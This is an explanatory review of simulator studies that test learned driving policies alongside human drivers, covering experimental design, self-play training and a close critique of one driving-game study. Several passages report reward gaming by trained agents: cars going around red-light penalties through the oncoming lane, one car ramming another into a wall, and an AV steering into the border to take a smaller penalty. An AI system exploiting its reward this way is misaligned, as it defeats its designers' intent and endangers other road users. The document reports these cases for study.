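# Testing learned driving policies alongside human drivers in simulators: designs, questionnaires and small samples

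## What these studies test and how they are set up

Researchers who build automated cars sometimes have ordinary people drive in a game or simulator alongside a car driven by a computer program. They want to see how the program compares with human drivers and how human drivers cope with it on the same road. Laboratories have used driving simulators since the early 1960s, mostly to study the person at the wheel, but these experiments also test the program driving the other car. The samples are small, usually about ten to fifty people.

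The program is often a *learned controller*, or driving policy, which has been trained, rather than given rules by an engineer, to turn what the car senses into steering, throttle and braking. One way to train it is imitation learning, which copies demonstrations by skilled drivers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the program finds its policy by trial and error, guided by a *reward* (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). The reward is a number that goes up when the car does something the engineers want and down when it does something they don't. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave their cars 0.25 for reaching each waypoint on the route. They deducted points for hitting another vehicle (more at higher speed), for crossing the stop line at a red light, and for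 any acceleration, forwards or sideways, above 3 metres per second squared.

A policy learns to do what the reward measures, which may not be what the engineers intended. In one simulator, the stop lines covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane and went around the red light without a penalty.

Other drivers are a less obvious source of problems. Many policies now train by *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive the other cars, so every driver it meets in training shares its habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained one such policy that seldom crashed among its own copies, but among replayed recordings of human drivers it rushed, swerved around other cars and drove through narrow gaps.

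A policy can score well in its training simulator and still be hard for people to drive beside. More simulation without human drivers would not show how hard, because replayed traffic does not respond the way real drivers do, as *DriveZero* (2026) acknowledges of its own training simulator, and no recording or traffic model can show how an encounter felt. To find out, researchers need a *human-in-the-loop study*, in which a live person drives and the other cars react in real time. The volunteers are mostly *lay participants*, people with no professional training in driving assessment or automated driving. They drive in *mixed traffic*, where automated vehicles (AVs) and human-driven cars share the road. "AV" here covers any car driven by a controller, including several in this literature whose controllers engineers wrote partly or wholly by hand.

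### Skill, sharing and acceptance

These studies tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the AV drives as well as a person on the same task. Lap times, lane keeping and crash counts can answer that, and the AV and the person need never meet. The second is whether people can share the road with the AV safely and without extra effort. To answer it, researchers have to put human drivers and the AV on the same road and record what happened, how much attention the drivers needed and how much strain they felt. The third is whether people accept the AV, judged by what they say about it when asked.

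A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to the others. In *Development and Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Abdelrahman (2023) built a driving game for eleven participants and trained a car by reinforcement learning to drive in it. The car averaged 59.67 seconds a lap, and the ten people with valid times averaged between 59.34 and 61.46 seconds, so the car's skill was comparable to theirs. Each person then shared the track with it for five laps. About a quarter of the shared laps (14 of 55) ended in what Abdelrahman classed as failed cooperation, yet ten of the eleven participants afterwards rated the car's driving as equal to human driving or better. Neither the lap times nor the ratings would have revealed the failures. The ratings didn't really measure acceptance either, because a person can think a car drives very well and still not want it in the next lane.

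A study can test how people share the road with an automated vehicle (AV) without testing a learned policy. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had people merge with an AV and with each other. The AV's controller was a planner with hand-tuned weights that predicts how the human will respond, not a trained policy. Collisions were somewhat more frequent with the AV, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet drivers looked at the AV for longer than at another human's car, and they less often felt safe after interacting with it.

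A car that gives way to everybody would be very easy to share a road with, but it might wait a long time at a busy junction. People could also say they don't want a skilful, easy-to-deal-with car around because they dislike the idea of a machine driving.

### The participant's seat

The participant's role strongly affects which of these questions a study can answer. Abdelrahman's participants raced the AV on the same track to the same finish line. This setup suits a comparison of driving skill, but it is less suited to studying how people share the road, because people tend to compete in a race. Some of his drivers ignored the lane rules to finish sooner, although he had explained the rules beforehand.

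The driver of a nearby car can better judge what sharing the road with an AV is like. In *TGLD* (2025), 36 people drove in their natural style and decided whether to let in a merging AV whose controller uses game theory. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) puts the participant at an intersection. One of its AVs combines a hand-designed decision procedure with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

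A passenger feels the braking and cornering and can judge comfort, but doesn't experience being cut off by the AV. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), 41 novices sat in a moving cockpit while a reinforcement-learning agent drove a racetrack. They were partly observers, because they were there to learn from the agent. A pure observer watches from outside, often on video, and can get through many clips in an hour, but has no control over the car and nothing at stake.

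Simulators range from cheap to very expensive. Wang, Osvalder and Höstmad (2025), in *Guidelines for using high-level driving simulators in user studies*, sort them into three levels: low (a computer and a monitor), middle (better screens and a realistic cab) and high (nearly surrounding screens, a full cockpit and a moving base). Abdelrahman's game ran on a personal computer. A common step up is a fixed-base rig, such as the one in *Cerebral haemodynamics during simulated driving*, which has a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors 90 centimetres from the driver. Researchers can also link simulators so that several people drive on one virtual road. Scarì and colleagues did this with two virtual-reality headsets, and *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) describes two linked rigs on which ten drivers, in five pairs, merged with each other and then filled in questionnaires.

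Adding hardware makes a simulator more realistic only in some respects. A fixed rig gives no feeling of acceleration, but a moving platform soon reaches the limit of its travel. The fourteen simulator specialists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed listed things to avoid even on the best machines, including prolonged acceleration and braking, wide sideways manoeuvres and estimating distances between vehicles (only one researcher named the last). Joining a motorway consists largely of accelerating and judging gaps, so these limits are a problem for studying it. They advise comparing conditions within the simulator and being cautious about treating its absolute values as if they came from a road.

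### A session from recruitment to debriefing

These studies differ less in procedure than in hardware. Teams usually recruit near the laboratory, so the participants are usually students. In *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, Hock, Kraus and colleagues warn that a poster about automated driving attracts volunteers who are keen to try it. The team then checks driving licences and screens for illness, tiredness and a history of simulator sickness, the nausea and dizziness that come from seeing motion the body does not feel. According to Hock and colleagues, 80 to 90% of participants report some symptoms and 5 to 30% feel too ill to finish, so the results describe only people who can tolerate the simulator. In *Tracking risk-taking behind the wheel*, three of the thirty professional drivers dropped out because of simulator sickness, even after screening.

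The experimenter then briefs the participants, and small differences in wording can affect what they expect of the system. If the experimenter mentions that a car has radar, some participants will expect it to detect objects through fog, and others will not know that radar helps. Hock and colleagues therefore recommend describing what the system can and cannot do, without listing its components. A first questionnaire covers driving experience and sometimes driving style. If the study uses a game, the questionnaire should also cover gaming experience, because an excellent driver who has never used a controller may drive a bad lap.

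Participants then need enough practice that they are not still learning to use the brakes when measurement starts. Published practice drives range from two minutes to two days, though Hock and colleagues cite a finding that the useful limit is about five minutes for most people and eight for those over 65. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), a study of people who supervise an automated car from inside it, participants rated their ability to handle the simulator after the trial drive. They then drove manually to give the researchers baseline readings.

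Participants then complete the main drives. Each version of the encounter that the team compares is a *condition*, and each run through one is a *trial*. The computer logs positions, speeds and collisions throughout. Some teams also record eye movements or heart rate, or give participants a button to report how safe they feel at that moment. Long sessions need breaks because people tire. In *Evaluation effects of two types of freeway deceleration markings in China*, participants drove for 54 minutes in total and rested for five minutes after every three drives.

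Participants know they can't get hurt in a simulator, so some teams offer money for careful driving and deduct from the payment for each crash. Hock and colleagues report that researchers consider it ethical to announce such a scheme and then pay everyone the same amount. After the drives, participants complete a questionnaire about the encounters and any sickness. Finally, the experimenter explains the purpose of the study and discloses any deception, such as the use of software to play some of the "other participants".

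### One merge, two drivers

In this invented example, a team wants to know how human drivers experience a learned controller joining the motorway next to them. Twenty participants drive in the inside lane, one at a time. A car comes down the ramp level with each participant and merges, and the participant rates how safe that felt from 1 to 5. The average rating is 3.

There is no way to tell whether that is bad, because an encounter with a merging car can be unpleasant whoever drives it. The team needs a *control condition*, the same encounter without the element being tested. Here that is a *human-human baseline*, in which a second person in a linked simulator drives the ramp car. The two sets of merges should match in everything else, including speed and starting gap. Scarì and colleagues did this by holding both cars on cruise control until the merging lane began. Abdelrahman had no such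 baseline, so it is impossible to say how many of the 14 failed laps would also have failed with two people on the track.

The team must also decide which participants meet which car. MacKenzie's *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* defines a *within-subject* design as one in which each participant goes through every condition. Suppose Anna, a generous rater, gives the human merge a 5 and the AV merge a 4, while Ben gives them 3 and 2. Both rate the AV one point lower, and the comparison shows this even though Anna's ratings are higher overall. If Anna met only the AV and Ben only the human, the AV would score 4 and the human 3, making the AV look safer. Large groups would even out such differences between raters, but twenty people may not be enough.

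Some studies have to use separate groups of participants, because someone who has learned that there are AVs on the road cannot unlearn it. Other studies use separate groups by choice, such as *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, which assigned 24 people to an aggressive automated driving style and another 24 to a defensive one.

In a within-subject design, each participant experiences both drivers, and the order can affect the ratings. Suppose the AV lowers felt safety by one point, and practice makes whichever car comes second feel half a point safer. Participants who meet the human driver first will show a gap (AV minus human) of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and those who meet the AV first will show −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. *Counterbalancing* assigns equal numbers of people to each order, so with ten in each, the average gap is −1, the true difference.

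Balancing the order works only if the carry-over is the same size in both directions. If a nasty merge with the AV leaves people on edge, later merges with human drivers may feel half a point less safe. Both orders then give −0.5, and the AV's effect on perceived safety appears to be half its true size. Balancing cannot correct this, although longer breaks between blocks may help.

Seven conditions can be presented in 5,040 different orders. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* used seven of these, spread evenly over the participants. Scarì and colleagues instead shuffled all forty trials, which also makes it harder for participants to guess who is coming down the ramp next. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* used neither method and notes that order may have affected its results.

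Participants should not know whether a person or a learned policy is driving the other car, or their opinions about robots will affect their ratings. Keeping this from them is called *blinding*. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a curtain between two simulators hid whether a person or a language-model-based controller was driving the other car. The paper calls the test double-blind, but that term normally means that the staff who deal with participants do not know either, and a curtain between the simulators does not ensure this.

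Blinding can also fail easily. Scarì and colleagues told participants that they would meet only each other, but painted the AVs different colours, so an attentive driver could learn to recognise them. In the invented study, both ramp cars would need the same paint. The second person would also have to sit and operate the wheel in every block, even when it is disconnected, because a participant who hears no one at the other wheel would know that the policy is driving.

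## Tests against recorded and simulated drivers

Most researchers who develop a driving policy never test it with people. A policy may need thousands of test drives, and a new version may be ready before the first volunteers have finished. Researchers therefore test in simulation, using recordings or programs in place of human drivers. Scarì and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that even controllers designed to deal with people are mostly tested this way. Tests with live drivers often involved few participants or few encounters. One of the most influential of these controllers was tested with eight participants, and in one of the most thorough evaluations, 24 participants encountered the controller three times each.

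### Recordings, formulas and copies

In *log replay*, the other cars repeat movements that sensors recorded on a real road, so the tested car has to cope with the speeds people drove at and the gaps they left. But if the tested car brakes where the original car kept going, the replayed car behind may run into it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separately count *at-fault* collisions, in which the other vehicle is in front at the moment of impact and the tested car is moving towards it. This rule excludes collisions where the tested car is hit from behind, but the tested car can still be counted as at fault when a replayed car cuts in and leaves no room to stop.

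Other simulators use traffic that responds. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, offers both replayed cars and reactive ones that follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give it as follows, with g here standing for the safe gap:

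dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²]

The left side is the car's acceleration. On the right, a is the strongest acceleration the driver uses, v is the current speed, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, and s is the distance to the car ahead. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration fades as the car nears v₀. A stationary car on an empty road accelerates at a, because both fractions are about zero. At the desired speed, the first fraction is 1 and the car stops accelerating. If the gap shrinks to g, the second fraction is 1 and a moving car brakes.

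IDM cars don't hit a car that slows down in front of them, but they behave oddly in other ways. Distelzweig and colleagues call them predictable, cooperative and uniform, while Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, describe them as uncooperative at junctions. Both descriptions fit the formula, which accounts for the car ahead but not for a car approaching from the side. Peng and colleagues also measured how varied the cars' paths were. IDM traffic scored 0.841, compared with 0.988 for recorded traffic and 0.987 for reactive cars that had learned from recordings.

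A simple planner can do well in such uniform traffic. On a widely used set of nuPlan scenes, a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores about 92 out of 100, so a high score there is weak evidence that a car can negotiate with other drivers.

Self-play can also serve as a test, with copies of the policy driving all the other cars and reacting skilfully. If the copies crash into each other, something is wrong with the policy, but a lack of crashes may mean either that it has learned to drive well or that it has only learned to drive with itself. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies for 100 billion steps and tested them during training. The at-fault collision rate stayed near zero among copies. In IDM traffic it was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily with longer training. The rate was highest in log replay, although this must be partly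 because the replayed cars would not give way.

### Conventions that people do not share

Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both move to their own left or both move to their own right. A reward for arriving without a crash is the same either way, so self-play may settle on either side, whatever the local law. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) make this point about the side of the road in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They add that copies of one policy, sharing the same habits, may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

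The problem does not arise in the same way in chess or Go, where self-play has been successful, because an opponent's mistake can only help. When players must cooperate, one player's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game in which the program picks a branch worth 8 points if its partner then plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. Driving falls somewhere between these cases, since drivers have their own destinations but share an interest in not colliding.

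Sisask and colleagues tested their self-play policy in 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, where a person driving it would expect to go first. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene. The reward contained no penalty for crossing the lines, and the copies of the policy had found another way of deciding who went first.

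### The Overcooked experiment

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested the general worry on people, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots, and score points for each soup they serve. The team trained some agents with copies of themselves and others within a population of agents. They trained another agent with a model of a human player, which they built by *behaviour cloning*, or fitting a network to predict what people did in recorded games. They had only about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchen layouts, and they set aside half of these to build a separate simulated human for testing.

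The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with each other but much worse with the simulated human, where the agent trained with a human model beat them. The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one type of agent across all five layouts. The agent trained with the human model scored clearly higher in three layouts and about the same as the best alternative in the other two.

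The difference between agent types was statistically significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but the analysis treated games as independent observations even when the same person played them. The 224 is roughly the number of observations counted as independent, and sixty people in three groups would give at most 57. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value would normally indicate.

In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would go round in a particular direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

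The gap was smaller with real people than with the simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapted. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, players worked out which route the agent kept taking and avoided it. The simulated human could not learn during a game.

They also suggested that human data might not be essential, and that training an agent on many different kitchens might force it into more general habits. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents trained by self-play across many environments cooperated successfully with human users, which supports this idea. So self-play seems most likely to produce a bad partner when training is narrow.

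### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used human data differently. They still trained their policy with copies of itself, but penalized it for departing from human driving habits. Cornelisse and colleagues scaled up this method in two steps in 2026.

They first train an *anchor*, a behaviour clone of recorded human driving. Given the observation o (what the car senses) at each recorded moment, the clone assigns a probability τ(a|o) to every possible action a. Training minimises the sum of −log τ(a|o) over the recorded actions, so the clone learns to give high probability to what the driver did. They then freeze the clone.

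The driving policy π then trains from scratch by self-play, minimising this loss:

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[ D_KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o) ) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy's network. L_PPO is the ordinary loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it pushes the policy towards more reward. The reward itself is bare: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. E is an average over the observations that the policy meets in its own driving, so the penalty also applies in situations that the recordings never covered. λ sets the strength of the penalty, at 0.075; with λ = 0 the method is plain self-play. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the anchor's:

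D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a|o) · log( τ(a|o) / π(a|o) ), summed over all actions a

At an invented junction, the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. One that brakes half the time has a divergence of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and one that brakes only a tenth of the time has about 1.76. Multiplying the last two by λ gives roughly 0.03 and 0.13, which are small next to a reward of 1. The penalty can therefore determine which of several safe behaviours the policy learns without stopping it from avoiding a crash.

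### What half an hour of driving bought

In 2024 Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained driving policies by self-play on 200 recorded scenes in a simulator called Nocturne, and anchored one policy to 30 minutes of human driving data. They tested on 10,000 new scenes. When they replaced the copies of the policy driving the other cars with replayed traffic, the collision rate rose from 8.9% to 27.3% for plain self-play and from 6.4% to 14.7% for the anchored policy. Anchoring helped, but both policies still collided too often to be safe on real roads.

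Cornelisse and colleagues trained the 2026 policies for 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, on up to 50,000 scenes. They again tested the policies on 10,000 held-out scenes and compared them with SMART, an imitation model that other researchers had trained on the full Waymo collection of recorded traffic.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions in log replay | Left the road |
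|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Collisions were also milder with an anchor. The car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of at-fault collisions, compared with 23.3% under plain self-play. The anchored cars also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Yet the 30-minute anchor drove poorly on its own, reaching the destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of replay scenes.

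The collision figures alone make the method look a little better than it is. Anchored cars left the road about twice as often as plain self-play cars, and the share of scenes completed without a collision or a road departure barely changed, from 96.7% with plain self-play to 96.8% with 30 minutes of data. The method still benefits other drivers, but it replaces some collisions with road departures, which mainly endanger the car's own passengers.

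On the 200 most interactive scenes, which are a harder test, the anchored policies had at-fault rates of 2.1 to 2.8% in log replay. Plain self-play had 4.9% and SMART had 2.7%, so the anchored policies' advantage over imitation largely disappeared. Against IDM cars, which react, unlike replayed ones, the anchored policies had rates of 2.2 to 3.6% and plain self-play had 3.8%. Variety in training mattered more than human data. Increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut plain self-play's at-fault rate in log replay on these scenes from 46.2% to 4.9%.

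Researchers also score how closely simulated driving matches the statistics of recorded driving, such as speeds and distances to the nearest object. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large pretrained imitation model, and *TerraZero* (2026), which uses no human demonstrations, both report such scores. A high score does not guarantee safe driving. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART had the best realism score (0.755, against 0.725 for anchored self-play), but its at-fault collision rate was more than twice as high.

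### What a live driver adds

Neither study tested its policy with people driving in real time. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) acknowledge that replayed drivers are an imperfect proxy and suggest tests with people in virtual reality. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) list their reliance on replays and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as a limitation. The anchor also comes from expert drivers driving Waymo's own recording cars, who may not drive much like the public.

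Some 2026 work used live drivers, but its controller was trained partly on human encounters, not by self-play. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, the autonomous vehicle matched the speed of each of 50 licensed New York drivers as they approached a four-way intersection, so that both cars arrived at about the same time. No live-driver test of an anchored self-play policy seems to have appeared by late 2026.

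Such a test could produce better or worse results than replay. People may learn an AV's habits and work around them, as the *Overcooked* players did, which would lower the collision count but leave them with more of the work. They may also learn that the AV always brakes and start pulling out in front of it. Tests with replayed or IDM cars can't capture either effect, because a replayed car repeats its recording and an IDM car follows the same formula in every encounter.

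Recorded and simulated drivers also provide no ratings. In the 63 junction scenes from Tartu, if only collisions are counted, every case where a main-road car braked for a side-road car is a success, even though a person driving the main-road car might have been frightened or just annoyed.

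## Driving games: eleven people and a trained car on one track

A driving game is the cheapest way to put a live driver next to a learned controller. Abdelrahman's game deserves a close look because he published the reward, the lap times and the unwanted behaviors his cars learned in training. He concludes that the AV reached human driving performance and that nobody can guarantee safety in mixed traffic. His data support a modest version of the first conclusion but have very little bearing on the second.

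### The track, the car and the reward

Abdelrahman built his track in Unity, a commercial game engine. The track has two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and gets harder as it goes on, from straights to sharp turns and boxes that block a lane. Solid borders line both sides, and a car that hits one goes back to the start line. This rule causes much of the odd behaviour in the study.

The car has a top speed of 40 km/h and no camera. Sixteen sensors measure the distance to the nearest object in different directions, up to 50 metres. A neural network takes in these readings, the car's own speed and a 0 or 1 indicating which lane to keep to, and outputs steering and throttle. When two cars share data, the network also receives the other car's sensor readings, speed and position.

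He trained the network by proximal policy optimisation, the method Cornelisse and colleagues also used, in four stages:

1. A car learns to drive alone in the right lane.
2. A car learns to drive alone in the left lane.
3. Both cars drive on the track. Only the left-lane car learns, and it receives the right-lane car's data.
4. The data go both ways, and only the right-lane car learns.

The reward looks like this:

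| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a checkpoint in its own lane | +1 |
| Passing a checkpoint in the other lane | −2 |
| Driving smoothly, per time step | +0.1 |
| Lap time | minus the time taken |
| Hitting an obstacle | −5 |
| Crashing | −10 |
| Reaching the finish line | +100 |
| The other car reaching the finish line ("caring", for connected cars) | +100 |

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest some quick checks for a table like this. One compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published reward functions the researchers could test this way gave the crash a higher score.

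Abdelrahman doesn't give the number of checkpoints, so suppose there are ten, and count only checkpoints, crashes and the driver's own finish. A parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5, which is the right order. But a full lap scores 110. If the car finishes with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and parking have the same expected score when 110p = 5(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.04. So the car should set off even if it crashes on 95 attempts out of 100. With more than twenty checkpoints, even a halfway crash scores higher than parking.

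The terms for time and smoothness could raise or lower this sum, depending on the units of time and the length of a time step, which Abdelrahman also leaves out. Such gaps are common. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described its training problem thoroughly. Knox and colleagues also exempt a racing game from their safety standard, and a reward that encourages reckless driving does no harm in a game, but Abdelrahman uses his game to draw conclusions about real roads.

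He seems to have adjusted the training by watching what the cars did. For example, some cars did not drive at all when the crash penalties were high. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Reward values chosen this way may suit only one track and one length of training, and nobody knows what they would produce elsewhere.

### How one car learned to ram the other

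When two cars trained together without sharing data, one developed a worse habit of driving up beside the other and pushing it into the border. The pushed car went back to the start line, and the first had the track to itself.

This behavior follows from the reward, though Abdelrahman calls it malicious and describes the cars as egoistic. Before he added the caring bonus, a nearby car could only lower the learner's score, by causing a crash, forcing it into the wrong lane or keeping it from the finish. The table has no penalty for making another car crash. Suppose the pusher loses the full 10 points for a crash but can carry on. Pushing still raises its expected score if an empty track makes it more than 10 percentage points likelier to finish, because finishing earns 100 points and a tenth of that is 10. If the push doesn't count as a crash for the pusher, it loses no points.

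He then ran the two cars together for 20 laps with no shared data, and 13 of the laps ended in a crash, although each car had driven ten laps alone without crashing. The solo laps therefore didn't predict how the cars would perform together. This may be the most useful result in the study, and it didn't require any volunteers.

The 13 crashes may not all have been rammings. Abdelrahman describes both cars as trained alone up to this stage, and a car trained without traffic may simply drive into other cars. He also says, when discussing a later test, that a car without shared data could not detect the other one properly with its distance sensors.

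Crashes fell to 1 in 10 laps when one car received the other's data, and to none in 10 when both did. He credits communication, but by then the cars had also practised together and he had added the caring bonus. The bonus alone might have been enough, since a car now loses 100 points if it keeps its partner from finishing. He would have had to make the changes one at a time to find out which mattered.

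The crash-free laps also came from two cars that had trained with each other, and they may not have avoided other opponents as well. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four drones to race together. These drones avoided each other almost perfectly, but when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing.

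### Eleven people drive alone

The eleven participants first told Abdelrahman how long they had been driving, whether they had played car games and how good they were at them. Five rated themselves as pros, four as intermediate and two as beginners. Each then drove five laps alone in the right lane.

The AV averaged 59.67 seconds a lap, faster than eight of the ten participants with valid times. The eleventh participant could not stay in the lane or avoid crashing, but Abdelrahman still counts the result as a win for the AV.

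The ten valid times are surprisingly close, with about two seconds, or less than 4%, between the fastest and the slowest. One self-rated beginner was quicker than three of the four intermediates. The likely reason is the top speed of 40 km/h. Experts and beginners go equally fast on a straight at full throttle, so lap times don't reflect most of the difference in skill between drivers. They also leave out what a driving examiner would check, such as mirrors, signals and giving way.

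The gaps are so small that the count of winners also depends on which AV laps are averaged. One pro averaged 59.70 seconds and lost to the AV, which averaged 59.67. Abdelrahman writes that he recorded five AV laps for the comparison, but 59.67 is the average of all ten laps in his appendix. The first five average 59.71, so using only those laps, this pro would have won, giving the pros three wins out of five instead of two.

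The AV had also trained on the track it was tested on. Abdelrahman moved the start line and the obstacles before the test so the car could not just repeat memorised movements, but the turns were the same. The participants got an introduction to the game, but he mentions no practice laps. In an earlier comparison, *Autonomous Racing using a Hybrid Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2021), ten players each practised for ten laps before the researchers recorded ten more.

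The study's best evidence of the AV's skill is a plot of its path beside one participant's. The two lines are nearly identical through the turns, but the AV kept to its lane better and passed the obstacles more precisely. The plot compares the AV with only one of the eleven participants, although that participant was the best driver among them.

The AV drove this track about as fast as people who were new to it and did not crash in ten laps. That result is much narrower than a claim of "human driving performance". Abdelrahman acknowledges as limitations that the track had no intersections, pedestrians or cyclists, and that a more engaging simulator might give more realistic results than a computer game.

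### Fifty-five shared laps

In the second experiment, each participant drove five more laps in the right lane, this time with the AV in the left. Abdelrahman counted cooperation as successful when both cars reached the finish line. The pros cooperated successfully in 22 of 25 laps, the intermediates in 13 of 20 and the beginners in 6 of 10.

He concludes from this that mixed traffic calls for professional drivers, and he recommends special academies to train people to drive among AVs. But the "professional drivers" in his study are five people who consider themselves good at car games. He asked all the participants how long they had been driving but breaks down the results only by gaming skill, so a taxi driver with thirty years' experience who had never played a racing game might well have counted as a beginner. The groups had five, four and two people, and with numbers that small, chance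 alone could plausibly produce differences of this size.

Throughout the shared laps, the AV received the position and sensor readings of the participant's car, which an ordinary car on the road would not send. If this shared data helped the two AVs avoid each other, an AV without it might also have interacted less well with human drivers.

In some laps the AV drove into the border by itself. Abdelrahman explains that it sometimes did this on purpose when a participant drove aggressively, because hitting the border returned it to the start line and carried a smaller penalty than hitting another car. His table gives no separate figure for borders, so the size of the difference is unclear. The same rule had earlier rewarded ramming. A real road has no start line to return to, and steering into a wall to escape an aggressive driver would be an accident. He doesn't report how many of the 14 failed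 laps ended this way, or who caused each one.

He reports that the AV reached the finish line sooner on average and attributes this to its superior driving, but the difference in lanes is a simpler explanation. Every participant had to drive in the right lane, and the left-lane AV averaged about 57.6 seconds when driving alone, two seconds faster than the right-lane AV.

Abdelrahman also wanted to find out whether the AV would give the human a chance to win, and people drive differently when they want to win. Geles and colleagues measured this with a five-time Swiss drone-racing champion, who flew ten solo races without a crash. In five one-on-one races against a learned policy, he got through only 53% of the course on average before crashing. He also flew faster, with a best first lap of 6.06 seconds in these races and 6.63 alone. The researchers think he was taking risks to catch up. This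 evidence comes from one drone pilot, but a commuter who would never race another car to a junction might easily do so in a game.

A human-human baseline would have helped with most of these problems. If pairs of people had also failed in 14 of 55 laps, the AV would have been no worse to share a track with than a person. A much lower count, such as 3, would have left a difference to explain. This baseline is easy to add in a game, since it takes a second set of controls and one more volunteer.

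Abdelrahman instead compares the shared laps with those of his connected AVs, which were safe in 90 and 100% of laps. Those cars had trained with each other on this track, while the participants had driven it five times and had never encountered the AV. One could equally compare the participants with the two unconnected AVs, which crashed in 65% of their laps, and conclude that people are excellent partners for an AV. Neither comparison shows that human drivers cause the danger. Safety surely can't be guaranteed in mixed traffic, but this is also true of traffic with only human drivers.

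At the end, Abdelrahman asked the participants to rate the AV's driving. Seven of the eleven thought it drove better than humans, three thought it was about equal and one thought it was worse. They could compare it with their own driving or with human driving in general, so it is hard to know which comparison they made.

The study is much better at finding faults in the AV than at measuring how well people cope with it. Abdelrahman discovered the ramming when he put a second car on the track, and the dives into the border when he put people on it. That is a good result for such a cheap set-up, and a team could fix both faults before inviting anyone into an expensive simulator.

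### Gran Turismo Sophy and the stewards

Racing has its own rules about how to treat other drivers, and human judges enforce them. Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, had to satisfy those judges as well as win. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it for a PlayStation game known for its realistic physics in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

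Speed was the easier part of training Sophy, which was faster than 95% of the players in the team's reference data within a day or two. After more than a week of further training, its average lap on one track roughly matched the best lap recorded there by any of more than 17,700 players. Eleven people are too few to provide a comparable benchmark.

Teaching Sophy racing etiquette took more work. Stewards decide which driver, if any, was to blame for a collision, and their rules leave a lot to judgement. Wurman and colleagues first designed the reward to penalise Sophy according to fault, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting cars much too aggressive. The team therefore penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made Sophy drive too cautiously, so they added a separate penalty for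 unsporting contact.

Abdelrahman's points table has no equivalent of the stewards. His cars lost points for their own crashes, but before the caring bonus they lost none when another car crashed. A human test driver who had been rammed would have reported the problem early in testing.

Sophy also had trouble racing people after training only against itself. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and a Sophy that has raced only its own copies will run into the back of the human's car. The team therefore added older versions of the agent and the game's slower built-in drivers to its training opponents. Even so, at the start of one race, eight copies of Sophy could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when human drivers were among them.

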